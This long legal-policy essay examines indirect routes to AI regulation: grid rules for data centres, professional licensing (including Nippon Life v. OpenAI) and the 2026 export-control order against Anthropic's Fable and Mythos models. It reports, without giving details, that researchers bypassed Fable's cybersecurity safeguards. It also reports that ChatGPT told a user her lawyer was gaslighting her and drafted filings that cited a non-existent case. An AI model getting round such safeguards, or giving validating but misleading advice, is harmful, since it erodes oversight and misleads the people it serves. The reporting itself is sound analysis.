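The best-known case is the Susquehanna nuclear plant in Pennsylvania. In 2024 Talen sold Amazon a data-centre site beside the plant, and PJM asked FERC to approve special connection terms that would let the plant send the site 480 megawatts instead of 300. The utilities Exelon and American Electric Power objected that the data centre would benefit from the grid without paying its share, and estimated that other customers could pay as much as $140 million a year as a result. FERC rejected the terms by two votes to one that November because PJM had not justified departing from its standard agreement. In June 2025 Talen and Amazon announced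 a larger deal, for up to 1,920 megawatts, under which PPL would deliver the power over the grid.

FERC then examined PJM's rules as a whole. In December 2025 it found them unjust and unreasonable because they did not make clear what co-located customers had to do or pay. K&L Gates' *FERC Orders PJM to Reform Tariff for Co-Located Generation and Load* explains the options that PJM must now offer:

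- standard network service, which covers the customer's full demand;
- interim network service, which PJM can interrupt before an emergency, until the necessary grid upgrades are complete;
- firm service up to a fixed number of megawatts;
- non-firm service for short periods, when the grid has capacity to spare.

Perkins Coie's *FERC Orders PJM To Revise Tariff To Accommodate Co-Located Load Arrangement* (2026) quotes FERC's example of a 1,000-megawatt data centre beside 900 megawatts of generation. The data centre could buy 100 megawatts of firm service, and PJM would plan only enough transmission and generating capacity for that amount. If the power plant failed, the data centre would have to cover the missing 900 megawatts by reducing its use, running backup generators or obtaining non-firm service. It would owe a penalty if it took more from the grid than it had reserved.

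Under PJM's older rules, a customer that needed 1,000 megawatts and generated 900 itself could pay transmission charges on only 100, but PJM still had to serve the customer if its generator stopped. FERC thought this left too little capacity in PJM's plans and shifted costs to other customers. It has now limited the generation a customer can deduct to 50 megawatts at a single location, with exceptions for existing contracts and for some factories that stop when their generator does, according to National Law Review's *FERC Takes Further Action on Co-Located Load* (2026).

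Co-located customers must also pay for second-by-second balancing of the grid and for the ability to restart it after a blackout. FERC bases these charges on the data centre's whole demand, which is 1,000 megawatts in the example.

A harder question is whether an old nuclear plant should serve one private buyer at all. NOVEC, an electricity cooperative in Virginia, told FERC that the public had already paid for many of these plants and borne the risk of building them. Constellation, which owns nuclear plants, replied that customers had paid for service, not for the assets. Constellation is probably right about ownership, but if a large plant stops supplying the wider market, other customers still need replacement power. FERC's rules partly address this problem. An existing plant cannot withdraw capacity to serve a co-located customer until the upgrades needed for reliability are in service,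 and the plant's owner must pay for those upgrades.

### Who decides when power is short

Several parties told FERC that states had jurisdiction over parts of these arrangements. FERC kept control of transmission and power plants' connections to the interstate grid, but accepted that states decide who may sell electricity at retail. PJM (2026) described the result as regulatory overlap, not a gap. Foley & Lardner's *FERC Opens New Paths for Co-Located Loads in PJM* notes that developers must therefore still deal with state franchise laws, which can give the local utility the sole right to sell electricity in its area.

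Exelon and the utility FirstEnergy then argued that the new services intruded on the states' power to decide when a retail customer loses supply. In June 2026 FERC answered that the companies had not identified any part of its order that intruded on this power. A group of industrial customers complained that FERC was regulating generators that never use the transmission system. FERC replied that it was only calculating transmission charges, and that these are plainly its responsibility.

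The Energy Department wanted FERC to go further and in October 2025 proposed federal rules for connecting loads above 20 megawatts to the transmission system, as POWER's *FERC Sets June Deadline to Rewrite Large-Load Grid Rules* reported. State commissions objected through their national association that connecting retail customers was a state responsibility. Akin Gump's *FERC Clears the Way for Co-Location* contrasts the department's position that large-load connections fall "squarely" within federal jurisdiction with FERC's reluctance to claim that authority in the PJM case.

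In June 2026, FERC again avoided a general claim of authority. It ordered the six regional grid operators under its jurisdiction to justify their rules for large customers or propose new ones. FERC said the orders left retail terms and the choice of power plants to the states. According to White & Case, FERC kept the department's proposal open for possible action in regions without a regional grid operator.

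The July 2026 capacity auction held by the grid operator PJM, in which power companies commit to be available in a future year, fell 6,831 megawatts short of what PJM needed for reliability. PJM proposed letting new large customers connect without matching new generation if they agreed to lose power before a grid emergency. FERC rejected most of the plan on 9 October (Howland, 2026, *FERC rejects most of PJM’s large load interconnection plan*). According to T&D World's *Largest US Grid Operator PJM Triggers ‘Maximum Gen Alert’*, FERC found that the plan put obligations directly on retail customers, chose which of them would lose power, and appeared to set a retail rate. PJM may still keep a registry of customers that use 50 megawatts or more.

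This fits with FERC's interruptible services, because a co-located customer can choose either those or standard service. The remaining problem is that a shortage affects the whole region, while each state decides which of its customers lose power first. Commissioner David Rosner thinks data centres without critical functions should lose power before ordinary customers, and Fox 32 Chicago's *Feds reject parts of plan aimed at protecting Chicago electricity customers* quotes him asking state regulators to write clear rules.

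PJM also wants to buy new generating capacity through a special procurement. FERC accepted the basic design in September but suspended it until 28 February 2027, partly because PJM had not justified how it would divide the cost among local areas (National Law Review, *FERC Suspends PJM’s Reliability Backstop Auction*). If PJM bought all 6,831 megawatts at the maximum average price of $555 per megawatt-day, the capacity would cost about $1.4 billion a year.

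The wider rules remained unsettled in late 2026. Major grid operators filed their proposals for connecting large loads with FERC on 16 November. PJM proposed to study new power plants and large customers together in a one-year review (Howland, 2026, *Grid operators file closely watched large load interconnection reforms at FERC*). Congress could also redraw the line between federal and state authority. IBTimes UK's *Democrats Plan Strict New Laws for the Tech Sector* reports that Democrats, who won both chambers in November, plan legislation to protect consumers from energy costs linked to data centres.

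### Power from an affiliate, or off the grid

xAI built its first large data centre in Memphis faster than the local utility could supply it, and ran it partly on gas turbines at the site. Environmental groups argued that the company needed air permits before it could run them, and in July 2025 the county health department issued a permit for 15. For a second Memphis data centre, an xAI affiliate called MZX Tech installed turbines across the state line in Southaven.

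A company that generates power only for itself is not a utility under wording like Pennsylvania's. It is less clear whether an affiliate that supplies the company with power is a utility, because the affiliate is a separate company with a customer. State courts have disagreed about similar but much smaller cases. In 2014, Iowa's Supreme Court held that a company selling power from rooftop solar panels to the city of Dubuque was not a public utility. In 2018, North Carolina's Supreme Court held that a non-profit selling solar power to a single church was a public utility.

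Under the Federal Power Act, transmission is interstate if electricity leaves one state and is consumed in another. Read literally, this could make the owner of a private line from Southaven to Memphis a public utility under the Act, even if the line served only one data centre.

New Hampshire removed much of the uncertainty under its own law in 2025. House Bill 672 exempts off-grid electricity providers from regulation as public utilities. Such a provider could therefore build a gas plant for a data centre and negotiate the price of its power without a rate case. FERC would probably have no jurisdiction either if the plant, the wires and the customer were all in New Hampshire and the provider sold only to the final user.

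The best argument for the exemption is that such a project cannot leave other customers paying for unused power lines. In return, the data centre gives up grid backup and must pay for its own spare generators. Households may still be affected, since the plant would compete with utilities for gas and turbines. The exemption does not cover arrangements like Susquehanna's, because that plant remains connected to the grid.

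### What utility commissions cannot control

*The Hidden Regulators*, a paper from NYU's CSMaP based on interviews with commissioners and staff in 12 states, argues that state utility commissions are becoming important AI regulators. It lists five powers that affect data centres: making rules, setting rates, issuing permits, planning and advising. Together, these powers can influence whether a company builds a data centre, where it goes and how it operates.

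Delaying a developer's grid connection would probably influence it more than raising its electricity price. A data centre that drew a constant gigawatt would use 8.76 million megawatt-hours a year. At an assumed price of $60 per megawatt-hour, the electricity would cost about $526 million, and a 20 per cent increase would add $105 million. The chips and buildings for such a site cost tens of billions of dollars, so a developer would often rather pay the increase than leave the chips idle for a year while it waited for a connection.

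None of this gives a commission authority over what a model does. Electricity statutes concern matters such as rates, reliability and the need for new lines. If a commission refused to connect a data centre until OpenAI tested a model for dangerous capabilities, OpenAI could argue that the commission had exceeded its statutory authority. A higher rate for training AI models than for streaming films would face a similar objection unless training imposed different costs on the grid. AEP Ohio's tariff is easier to defend because it deals with the cost of serving large new customers.

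A utility commission's authority also ends at the state border. A developer that cannot get electricity in Ohio can rent computing power in Texas and sell the finished model to customers in Ohio.

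## Professional licensing laws and general-purpose chatbots

Laws that license lawyers, doctors and therapists come closer than electricity law to regulating what a model does, because they control who may give certain kinds of advice. People already ask chatbots for such advice. *Nippon Life v. OpenAI and the Future of AI Legal Work* (Kalish, 2026) cites two studies that found signs of AI writing in more than 18 per cent of the court papers filed by people without a lawyer.

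States grant professional licences to individual people. Applicants must train, pass an examination and usually show good character. A board or court can later suspend or revoke the licence for misconduct. Unauthorised-practice laws forbid anyone without a licence to do the profession's work, and title-protection laws forbid them to call themselves a doctor, psychologist or lawyer. A company such as OpenAI cannot sit the bar exam, so these laws can forbid it to practise but give it no way to qualify.

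### Who is practising?

A tenant who gets advice from a chatbot on how to answer an eviction notice is not breaking the law, because people may represent themselves, with or without software. If a lawyer used the chatbot to advise the tenant, the lawyer would be practising law and would be responsible for the advice.

The companies are harder to classify. A start-up that sells an eviction adviser built on another company's model has chosen the use, written the model's instructions and advertised the service, so it looks more like a practitioner than the model's developer does. OpenAI both develops ChatGPT and offers it to the public, but ChatGPT is a general tool and its users choose what to ask. If the tenant runs a downloaded model on a home computer, probably nobody is practising law.

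Courts have considered whether self-help books and simpler software amount to practising law without a licence. In 1967 New York's highest court held that a popular guide to avoiding probate was not the practice of law, since its author was not advising anyone in particular. In 1999 a federal judge in Texas held that Quicken Family Lawyer, a program that asked users questions and filled in forms, was unauthorised practice. The Texas legislature quickly exempted software that carries a clear warning that it is no substitute for a lawyer, and an appeals court vacated the ruling. In 2011 a federal judge in Missouri let a case against LegalZoom continue, mainly because the company's employees helped prepare customers' documents. ChatGPT tailors its answers far more than Quicken Family Lawyer did, but no employee reads them before the user does.

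### Nippon Life v. OpenAI

Graciela Dela Torre settled a disability claim against the insurer Nippon Life in January 2024 and gave up any further claims. A year later she wanted to reopen the case, but her lawyer told her she could not. According to the insurer, she gave ChatGPT her correspondence with the lawyer and asked whether he was gaslighting her, and it answered yes. She dismissed her lawyers and used ChatGPT to draft a motion to reopen, which the court denied. She made more than 60 filings across two lawsuits, and at least one cited a case that does not exist.

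In its complaint of 4 March 2026, Nippon Life accused OpenAI of interfering with the settlement, aiding an abuse of the courts and practising law without a licence (Nippon Life 2026). It wants $300,000 for its costs, $10 million in punitive damages and an order forbidding OpenAI to practise law in Illinois. The licensing claim relies on an Illinois statute from the 1800s that bars any "person" from practising law without a licence. The state's courts define practice broadly, to include preparing court papers and "all advice to clients" on legal matters.

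The complaint is inconsistent about who it accuses of practising law. Some paragraphs accuse ChatGPT and point out that it does not belong to the Illinois bar, while others accuse OpenAI of practising through ChatGPT. OpenAI used this inconsistency in its motion to dismiss, filed in May. RTÉ quotes the motion's argument that ChatGPT "is not a person" and does not use legal knowledge or skill. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Dismissal Motion Says ChatGPT Is Mere Tool, Not Attorney* (2026) reports that OpenAI called ChatGPT a tool that uses statistics to predict words.

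This defence works well for ChatGPT but less well for OpenAI, because Illinois law generally allows "person" to include a corporation. Nippon Life replied that OpenAI is responsible for its tool.

OpenAI can consistently deny practising law and tell the court that ChatGPT "advances access to justice", though Kalish thinks these positions conflict. A legal textbook also improves access to justice without its publisher practising law. The harder problem for OpenAI is that ChatGPT drafted papers for Dela Torre's case from her own correspondence, which is closer to a lawyer's work than to publishing a textbook. OpenAI's best answer may be that Dela Torre was never its client and filed the papers herself.

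A 1917 Illinois statute that specifically bans corporations from providing legal services to customers would have fitted the case better, but Nippon Life relied on an older one. If the judge decides that the older statute covers only individuals, another plaintiff could still try suing under the 1917 statute.

The insurer's other two claims depend more on what OpenAI knew and intended. Nippon Life has cited a report in which OpenAI described its AI agents as "hyperfocused" on a goal when they hacked into another company. That description may help show that software can behave purposefully, but it does not show that OpenAI wanted Dela Torre to break her settlement. By 9 October 2026, both sides had filed their arguments on the motion to dismiss, and the judge had not ruled.

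### Illinois, California and Utah

Three states have written new rules instead of relying on old ones.

Illinois's *Wellness and Oversight for Psychological Resources Act*, in force since August 2025, forbids any individual or company from offering therapy to the public, including through AI, unless a licensed professional conducts it. Licensed therapists may use AI for scheduling and record-keeping, but not to conduct therapeutic conversations or detect clients' emotions.

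The act plainly covers an app that advertises an "AI therapist", but ChatGPT is a borderline case. The act defines therapy as services to "diagnose, treat, or improve" someone's mental health, and a long conversation with a grieving user might qualify. However, it exempts self-help materials that are open to the public and do not purport to be therapy. OpenAI would probably rely on that exemption, although "materials" sounds more like a workbook than a conversation. The maximum penalty is $10,000 per violation, but the act does not specify how to count violations. The penalty would be trivial for OpenAI unless the state could count each conversation separately.

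California's *Assembly Bill No. 489* (2025) applies the state's existing rules on health-care titles to anyone who "develops or deploys" an AI system that uses those titles in its advertising or functionality. It also prohibits AI systems from implying that a licensed human is providing the advice. A chatbot may therefore suggest a diagnosis without breaching this law if it makes clear that it is not a doctor, but it may not introduce itself as "Dr Lee". If a start-up gave that name to a chatbot built on OpenAI's model, the law would cover the start-up, but OpenAI could argue that it had developed only the model, not the system that used the title.

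The law took effect on 1 January 2026. Each profession's board enforces it, and each use of a prohibited term is a separate violation. The California Board of Psychology's *Legislative Advisory* treats a chatbot that poses as a psychologist as unlicensed practice and lists cease-and-desist letters and citations among the possible responses.

Utah's AI policy office can exempt a company from some rules under an agreement that also binds the relevant regulators. In January 2026 the state announced such an agreement with Doctronic, a health-technology start-up. Medical Economics (2026) reported that Doctronic's software is allowed to renew some prescriptions for conditions such as hypertension, diabetes and thyroid disease without a physician's approval. Quarles' *Utah Authorizes AI-Based Prescription Renewals* notes that the software is not allowed to issue a first prescription. The AI Institute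 for Gastroenterology's *Utah's AI Regulatory Sandbox* adds that the trial excludes controlled substances and that the software must refer doubtful cases to a clinician.

Eleven of the 14 members of Utah's medical licensing board objected in a letter of 20 April, which the Utah Department of Commerce answered in *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026). The trial was still running on 6 May, when the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Policy Memorandum* (2026) considered whether Doctronic should need access to a patient's existing health records. The agreement lasts 12 months from signing. The Institute says the trial began in October 2025, three months before the announcement, so the first term has either ended or will end early in 2027. It is unclear whether Utah has extended the agreement.

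| | Illinois law on legal practice | Illinois therapy act | California AB 489 | Utah agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Technique | An old ban, unchanged | A new ban on an activity | A ban on claiming a title | A supervised exemption |
| Who is covered? | Any "person" without a licence | Any individual or company, including therapists who use AI | Anyone who develops or deploys the system | Doctronic |
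| What act does it regulate? | Practising law | Offering therapy | Implying that a licensed human gives the advice | Renewing prescriptions |
| Which authority has jurisdiction? | The courts | The state's professional regulation department | The board for each health profession | The AI policy office and the licensing division |
| What duty follows? | Hold a licence | Have a licensed professional conduct the therapy | Avoid protected titles | Follow safety checks and report to the state |
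| What happens on breach? | Contempt of court, and damages if Nippon Life succeeds | Up to $10,000 per violation | Court orders and existing penalties | Depends on the agreement, which can include fines and restitution |

California's technique is the easiest to apply, because an investigator can check whether a chatbot called itself a doctor without judging its advice. But it does the least about bad advice. Utah's exemption produces evidence about how well the software works, but officials have to negotiate it for one company and one task at a time, so it would be hard to cover everything ChatGPT does this way. National Law Review mentions earlier agreements on a mental-health app for teenagers and software that helps diagnose dental conditions.

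### Is professional advice protected speech?

Much legal and psychological advice consists only of words, so a developer could argue that the First Amendment protects it. The US Supreme Court strengthened that argument on 31 March 2026 in *Chiles v. Salazar*. Kaley Chiles, a licensed counsellor, challenged Colorado's ban on conversion therapy for minors as it applied to her conversations with clients. The law let her support a client's sexual orientation or gender identity but not help the client try to change it. The Court held 8–1 that this discriminated by viewpoint, and sent the case back for the lower courts to apply stricter scrutiny.

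Colorado had argued that it was regulating treatment. Justice Gorsuch replied that speech does not become conduct because a state calls it that, and that licensed professionals have much the same free-speech rights as everyone else. He thought licensing laws had traditionally set the qualifications for entering a profession, and that this did not let a state dictate a professional's opinions. He said malpractice suits differ because the patient must prove an injury. Justice Jackson dissented, objecting that Chiles was "not speaking in the ether" but treating minors as a licensed professional (quoted in Stohr, 2026, *Supreme Court Rules Against LGBTQ ‘Conversion Therapy’ Ban*).

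*Chiles* is unlikely to protect prescription renewals in Utah, because they involve more than speech. California's law also looks fairly safe from a free-speech challenge, since falsely claiming a licence resembles fraud. Title rules are more vulnerable if they ban accurate descriptions. The Center for Individual Rights is challenging a Louisiana law that stops licensed counsellors from describing their work as "psychological".

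The two Illinois laws are harder to assess. They restrict who may give advice, regardless of the adviser's opinions. Justice Kagan wrote in *Chiles* that a viewpoint-neutral law would raise "a different and more difficult question". Gorsuch's comments on qualifications help Illinois, but he also wanted evidence of a long tradition and noted that the first state bill to license counsellors apparently dates only from 1976. Licensing of lawyers has a longer but mixed history. Illinois's highest court enforced a licensing rule in 1841, but New Hampshire opened the profession to every citizen over 21 in 1842.

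Before *Chiles*, a federal appeals court considered a similar ban in New York, which stops people who are not lawyers from giving legal advice. Upsolve, a non-profit, wanted to train non-lawyers to advise defendants in debt-collection cases. In 2025 the Second Circuit accepted that the ban restricted their speech but applied a more lenient test than strict scrutiny because the ban did not depend on the message, though another court might disagree after *Chiles*.

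OpenAI would also have to show that ChatGPT's answers are OpenAI's own speech, or that users have a right to receive them. OpenAI's claim in the Nippon Life case that ChatGPT merely predicts words makes the first argument more awkward.

### People who cannot afford a professional

The strongest policy argument against strict licensing is that many people cannot afford a lawyer or therapist, so without a chatbot they often get no advice. Banning chatbots from giving such advice would deprive them of good answers as well as protect them from bad ones. Utah makes a similar argument for its trial, which it hopes will shorten waits for prescription refills and prevent gaps in treatment.

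Professions may also want protection from competition. National Law Review's *Illinois Bans AI Therapy, Preserves Human Oversight in Care* (2025) reports that the therapy act's stated aims include protecting human providers' jobs. The California Medical Association co-sponsored AB 489, according to the Medical Board of California's *Legislative Analysis* (2025).

The consumer-protection reply is that people who need advice are poorly placed to judge it. Dela Torre, for example, had a lawyer who gave her correct advice, but by Nippon Life's account ChatGPT persuaded her to ignore it. Bad legal advice can also harm people who never asked for it, such as the insurer, which was left with a $300,000 bill. A client can report a lawyer to the licensing authorities, which can stop the lawyer from practising, but they have no such power over ChatGPT.

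This reply justifies some protection, but not necessarily a ban. A state could require clear warnings and a referral to a human in urgent cases, and let people sue when bad advice hurts them. Stanford Law School's *Designed to Cross* argues that the Nippon Life case is really about an unsafe product. A Florida pastor claims that ChatGPT's medical advice led him to delay care until he had a massive pulmonary embolism (Law360's *Fla. Pastor Sues OpenAI Over ChatGPT Health Advice*). He will have to prove that the advice caused the harm, which may be difficult, but a court could compensate him without deciding whether OpenAI practises medicine. But such suits come too late to prevent the first injury, so there is still a good case for licensing rules where one wrong answer could kill someone.

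### Training and general capabilities

Professional licensing law applies when someone offers advice, claims a title or issues a prescription, so it does not apply to training a model. Nippon Life notes in its complaint that ChatGPT scored 297 on the Uniform Bar Examination. A human applicant could use such a score to qualify for a licence, but it has no legal effect for a model.

Even if Nippon Life wins its injunction, OpenAI might be able to comply by blocking legal requests from users in Illinois, and the same model could still draft court papers for people in Indiana. OpenAI already tried a milder restriction on 29 October 2025, when it changed its terms to prohibit the use of ChatGPT for tailored legal advice, but this did not remove the model's ability to give such advice.

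The most dangerous uses of a model may not involve a licensed profession. Someone who asks for help with a cyberattack is not seeking legal or medical advice, and a bar association has neither the authority nor the expertise to test whether a model can provide that help. A legislature could require a licence for the model itself, but it would need a different kind of statute and regulator. Utah may learn a lot about prescription refills from Doctronic's reports, but it will not learn from them whether a general-purpose model can help someone design a virus.

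## Export licensing and the June 2026 order against Anthropic

Congress has never passed a law requiring a licence for a general-purpose AI model. But for 18 days in June 2026, Anthropic needed a licence before it could let any foreign national use its two newest models. The Commerce Department imposed the requirement under export-control law, which normally governs technologies such as advanced chips, lasers and encryption software. The government had never before enforced export controls to restrict access to an AI model, according to Rozenshtein's *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (2026).

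### The order and the shutdown

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on 9 June. Both use the same underlying model (Anthropic, *Redeploying Fable 5*, 2026). Fable was for the general public and had strong safeguards against misuse, especially in cyberattacks. Mythos had fewer safeguards, and Anthropic offered it only to a small group of trusted partners for defensive security work.

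At 5:21 p.m. on Friday 12 June, Anthropic received a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick. The letter required the company, until further notice, to apply for a licence before supplying either model "to any destination worldwide or to any 'foreign person' wherever located" (News Times, *Lutnick’s letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models*, 2026). Lutnick threatened criminal and civil penalties.

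Anthropic switched both models off for everyone that evening, although the order did not restrict American users. The company had no reliable way to check a user's nationality in real time, and the Atlantic Council reports that it may have had as little as 90 minutes to comply. Blocking foreign internet addresses would not have been enough, because the order also covered foreign nationals living in the United States, including Anthropic employees.

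R Street Institute's *The Fable Fiasco* argues that export controls work only where there are physical chokepoints, such as a warehouse an inspector can visit. The shutdown suggests a different problem. A developer that hosts a model on servers it controls can cut off every user within hours but cannot easily cut off only foreign users.

Both sides trace the order to a report by researchers at Amazon, which invests in Anthropic and supplies it with cloud computing. The researchers had found a way past some of Fable's cybersecurity safeguards. David Sacks, the former White House AI czar, said the administration asked Anthropic to fix the problem or withdraw the model, and that Anthropic refused. An unnamed White House official called the controls "a last resort after begging them for hours to work with us". Jeffrey Kessler, who heads the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security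 (BIS), later told a House committee that the government had evaluated the risks itself, as S&P Global (2026) reported.

Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) instead describes a narrow bypass that exposed a few minor, already known software flaws. In later tests, less capable models found the same flaws, and every model Anthropic tried could reproduce the one working attack in the Amazon report. The Miami Herald's *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* reports that a person close to the company told Reuters the government had tested Fable before its release and approved it.

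Anthropic's tests make the order look disproportionate, since an attacker could have got the same help from a weaker model. Officials could still reasonably have worried that someone would find a broader bypass, which Anthropic expects to happen eventually. But they never publicly identified a specific threat, and the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic made it easy to suspect other motives.

In a second letter on 26 June, Lutnick allowed Anthropic to supply Mythos to a list of approved organisations without a licence and to let its foreign employees use the model again. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* reported that Fable remained under the original order. On 30 June Lutnick withdrew the controls on both models, and Anthropic restored Fable worldwide the next day.

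By then Anthropic had trained a new filter that blocked the Amazon technique more than 99 per cent of the time, although it also blocked more harmless coding requests. The company had agreed to look for security risks, report malicious activity and coordinate with the government on future models. Anthropic no longer needed a licence to supply Mythos, but the model stayed limited to approved American organisations. The company said it was still working with the government to extend access to other partners.

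### The legal mechanism

The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 lets the Commerce Department require licences for exports of civilian products that also have military uses. The department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) does this through the Export Administration Regulations. Exporters normally check BIS's published list of controlled items to work out whether they need a licence for a particular product and destination.

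BIS can also send a company an "is-informed" letter, which tells the company that it now needs a licence for a specified export. The letter takes effect immediately, without public consultation. BIS has used such letters to block sales of advanced chips to China. Kessler told the House committee that the letters do not require formal approval from the State, Defense and Energy departments, which review ordinary licence applications.

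Lutnick cited two legal grounds for his letter. One was 15 C.F.R. 744.22, a regulation that lets BIS require a licence if there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach military-intelligence users in certain countries, including China, Russia and Venezuela. In an analysis on Mondaq, the law firm Mayer Brown thinks the models' reported hacking abilities give this concern some factual basis. It is much harder to see how the regulation justifies requiring a licence for every foreigner in the world, including those with no apparent link to military intelligence, such as staff at a Canadian hospital. Mayer Brown found no precedent for such a broad requirement on these grounds.

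The government's best reply is that it cannot tell who is behind an account. A Chinese intelligence officer could sign up through a company in Canada. That might justify strict identity checks, or a ban in places where such evasion is common, but the government did not explain in its letter why only a worldwide requirement would work.

The other ground was 50 U.S.C. 4817(b)(1), which requires the Commerce Department to control emerging technologies that are essential to national security. An export-control expert told Reuters that the department had never used this power. The wording partly helps the government, because it lists is-informed letters as an example of a temporary control. But the power applies to technologies that the government has identified through an interagency process with public comment.

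Two Democrats and two Republicans in the House sent Lutnick a letter, Office of Rep. Liccardo's *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (2026), asking whether he had followed that process and on what basis the department could skip it. Kessler later testified that no interagency review was necessary. His testimony fairly describes is-informed letters in general, but it does not explain how AI models came to be an identified technology under this section.

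The order covered foreigners inside the United States because of the deemed-export rule. If an engineer in California shows a controlled chip design to a Chinese colleague, the law treats this as an export to China, even if the design never leaves the building. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* quotes the rule, which applies to any "release" of technology or source code to a foreign person. Citizens and permanent residents do not count as foreign persons.

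Most of the legal dispute is about whether Anthropic exports or releases anything when someone uses Claude. The answer depends on whether the government is trying to control the model's weights, particular outputs or access to the running model.

### Controlling the weights

Export law applies most clearly to model weights. If Anthropic sent Fable's weights to a company in Germany, that company could run the model without Anthropic's help, so it would be hard to deny that Anthropic had exported technology.

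The control list currently has no entry for model weights. The Biden administration created one for some models in January 2025, but the Trump administration abandoned the rule that May. An is-informed letter can still require a license to export weights because it does not depend on the list.

The deemed-export rule excludes object code, the form of a program that a computer runs and people cannot easily read. Weights resemble object code in this respect, but the Harvard Law Review essay concludes that giving someone access to them is probably a release of technology. That seems right for a researcher who can copy, study and modify the weights.

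An export control on Fable's weights would not have stopped the public from using the model, because the weights stay on servers that Anthropic controls or rents. Rozenshtein points out that such a control would mainly affect Anthropic's foreign employees. It might exclude some of the researchers who could fix the security problem and, in the long run, make it harder for American developers to recruit from abroad.

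### Controlling particular outputs

The regulations define technology broadly, as information needed to develop, produce or use a controlled item. Some cyberattack tools are controlled items. If Claude gave a user in another country detailed instructions for building one, the answer itself might be a controlled export, just as an American engineer's email containing the same instructions might be. Rozenshtein considers this argument plausible. It does not depend on whether Anthropic has released the model, because the user plainly receives the answer.

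But hardly any of Fable's outputs would qualify. A translated menu or a sales forecast does not help anyone build a cyberweapon. To justify cutting off all foreigners, the government would have to show that Anthropic's safeguards were too weak to block the dangerous answers, and the two sides disagreed about whether they were.

Lutnick did not make this argument in his letter. He named the models and did not identify any output, or any controlled item that an output would help someone build. The Harvard Law Review essay adds that, according to BIS, potential access to technology is not a release. An answer that Claude has not yet written is at most potential technology.

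A narrower order might have been easier to defend. Commerce could have required a licence for answers containing working attacks on specified kinds of system, and left Anthropic to decide how to block those answers. Most foreign customers could then have kept using Fable.

### Controlling API access

Someone who uses Fable over the internet never sees the weights or the source code. In advisory opinions in 2009, 2011 and 2014, BIS said that remote use of software is not an export if no technology or source code is transferred. Cloud companies have relied on those opinions since, and BIS still had them on its website when Mayer Brown wrote its analysis.

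The government's best argument is that a foreign military cares about what a model can do for it, not where the weights are. In *Two Export-Control Readings of the Fable 5 Suspension*, Loveless states the government's case that export controls have long covered intangible technology, and that a frontier model is the sort of civilian product with military uses that they exist to govern. This is a good reason for Congress to control access, but it is less convincing as a reading of the word "release".

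Officials could also point to distillation, in which a developer trains its own model on another model's answers to a huge number of questions. Anthropic itself has accused Chinese companies of this. If distillation can copy much of a model's ability, selling unlimited access resembles transferring the technology.

The Harvard Law Review essay argues that the possibility of distillation should not turn access to a model into a controlled release, because the deemed-export rule excludes object code even though a skilled programmer can sometimes reconstruct source code from it. The analogy is persuasive when applied to an ordinary customer, who is not distilling anything, but weaker for a rival laboratory that sends millions of carefully chosen questions. Commerce could probably write a rule aimed at that kind of querying.

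In January 2026, the House passed the Remote Access Security Act, which would let BIS regulate remote access to items under its regulations. The bill was still pending when Mayer Brown discussed the order. Mayer Brown and Rozenshtein both treat the bill as evidence that BIS lacks this power now. The evidence is modest, because legislators sometimes propose a law just to settle a doubt about existing law. Enacting the bill would remove most of the difficulty over API access, but Commerce would still need a reason to cover every foreigner.

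### How strong was the government's case?

Rozenshtein and the Harvard Law Review essay disagree less than they seem to. Rozenshtein called the legal basis "facially plausible" on 15 June, the day before Bloomberg published the letter, so he had to guess which powers Lutnick was using. He also doubted that remote use of a model counts as an export. The essay came after the letter was public and described the legal basis as novel and uncertain.

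The essay has the better argument about the order Lutnick actually issued. Commerce had a plausible claim to control Fable's weights and a more limited claim to control some outputs, but the order applied to all access. After *Loper Bright*, a court would interpret the statute for itself, and BIS has long said that remote access is not an export, which would count against the government. But judges are often reluctant to second-guess officials about national security, so a challenge might still have failed.

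Other laws would have been no easier to use. The International Emergency Economic Powers Act of 1977 covers a wider range of transactions, and the Treasury has used it to restrict some cloud services to Russia. But Congress has barred the government from using the act to control "informational materials", which might include a chatbot's answers.

Anthropic complied and negotiated, but its customer Legion LegalTech sued. Legion, a legal software company with employees in Canada, had built its platform on Fable. It filed the suit in Washington, D.C., on 23 June and asked a judge to cancel the order, according to The Next Web (2026). Legion argued that Commerce had exceeded its powers under the Export Control Reform Act and other laws, and that the order interfered with Legion's contractual right to use the model (MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US* (2026)).

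The case ended without a ruling because Legion dropped it after Anthropic restored access, as its lawyers confirmed in Spencer Fane's *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360* (2026). As a result, no court has decided whether using a model over the internet can be an export, and Commerce could send a similar letter to another developer.

### Executive Order 14409

Ten days before the letter, Trump had signed Executive Order 14409, in which he seemed to promise a gentler approach. The order, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), directed officials to set up a voluntary review of powerful models by 1 August.

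The review starts with a classified benchmark that measures how well a model can carry out cyberattacks and other cyber operations. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides whether a model scores highly enough to be a "covered frontier model". A developer can then give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to "other trusted partners", and can work with officials to choose those partners.

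An earlier draft had allowed 90 days. Tillipman (2026), in *‘Voluntary’ Until the Government Is Your Customer*, reports that the White House cancelled a signing ceremony after Sacks and other technology leaders objected. Trump signed the shorter version 12 days later.

Under the order, the 30 days run before release to the trusted partners, though many people describe them as a delay before public release. Just Security's *AI 'Regulation' in the Chokepoint State* notes that the order neither defines a trusted partner nor limits how long partners can have exclusive access to the model. A developer and the government could agree to keep a model from the public indefinitely.

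One clause of the executive order states that nothing in the section authorises a "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for new models. The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* calls the export controls a stark contradiction of this promise. They did contradict it politically, but the clause legally limits only the section that contains it, and Lutnick relied on a separate statute. A President can also change an executive order at any time, and this one creates no rights a developer could enforce in court.

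A weakness of the voluntary approach is that a major developer might decline to take part, as the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) points out. The review is also designed around cybersecurity, and the order does not provide for testing whether a model could help someone make a biological weapon.

### GPT-5.6 and the unpublished framework

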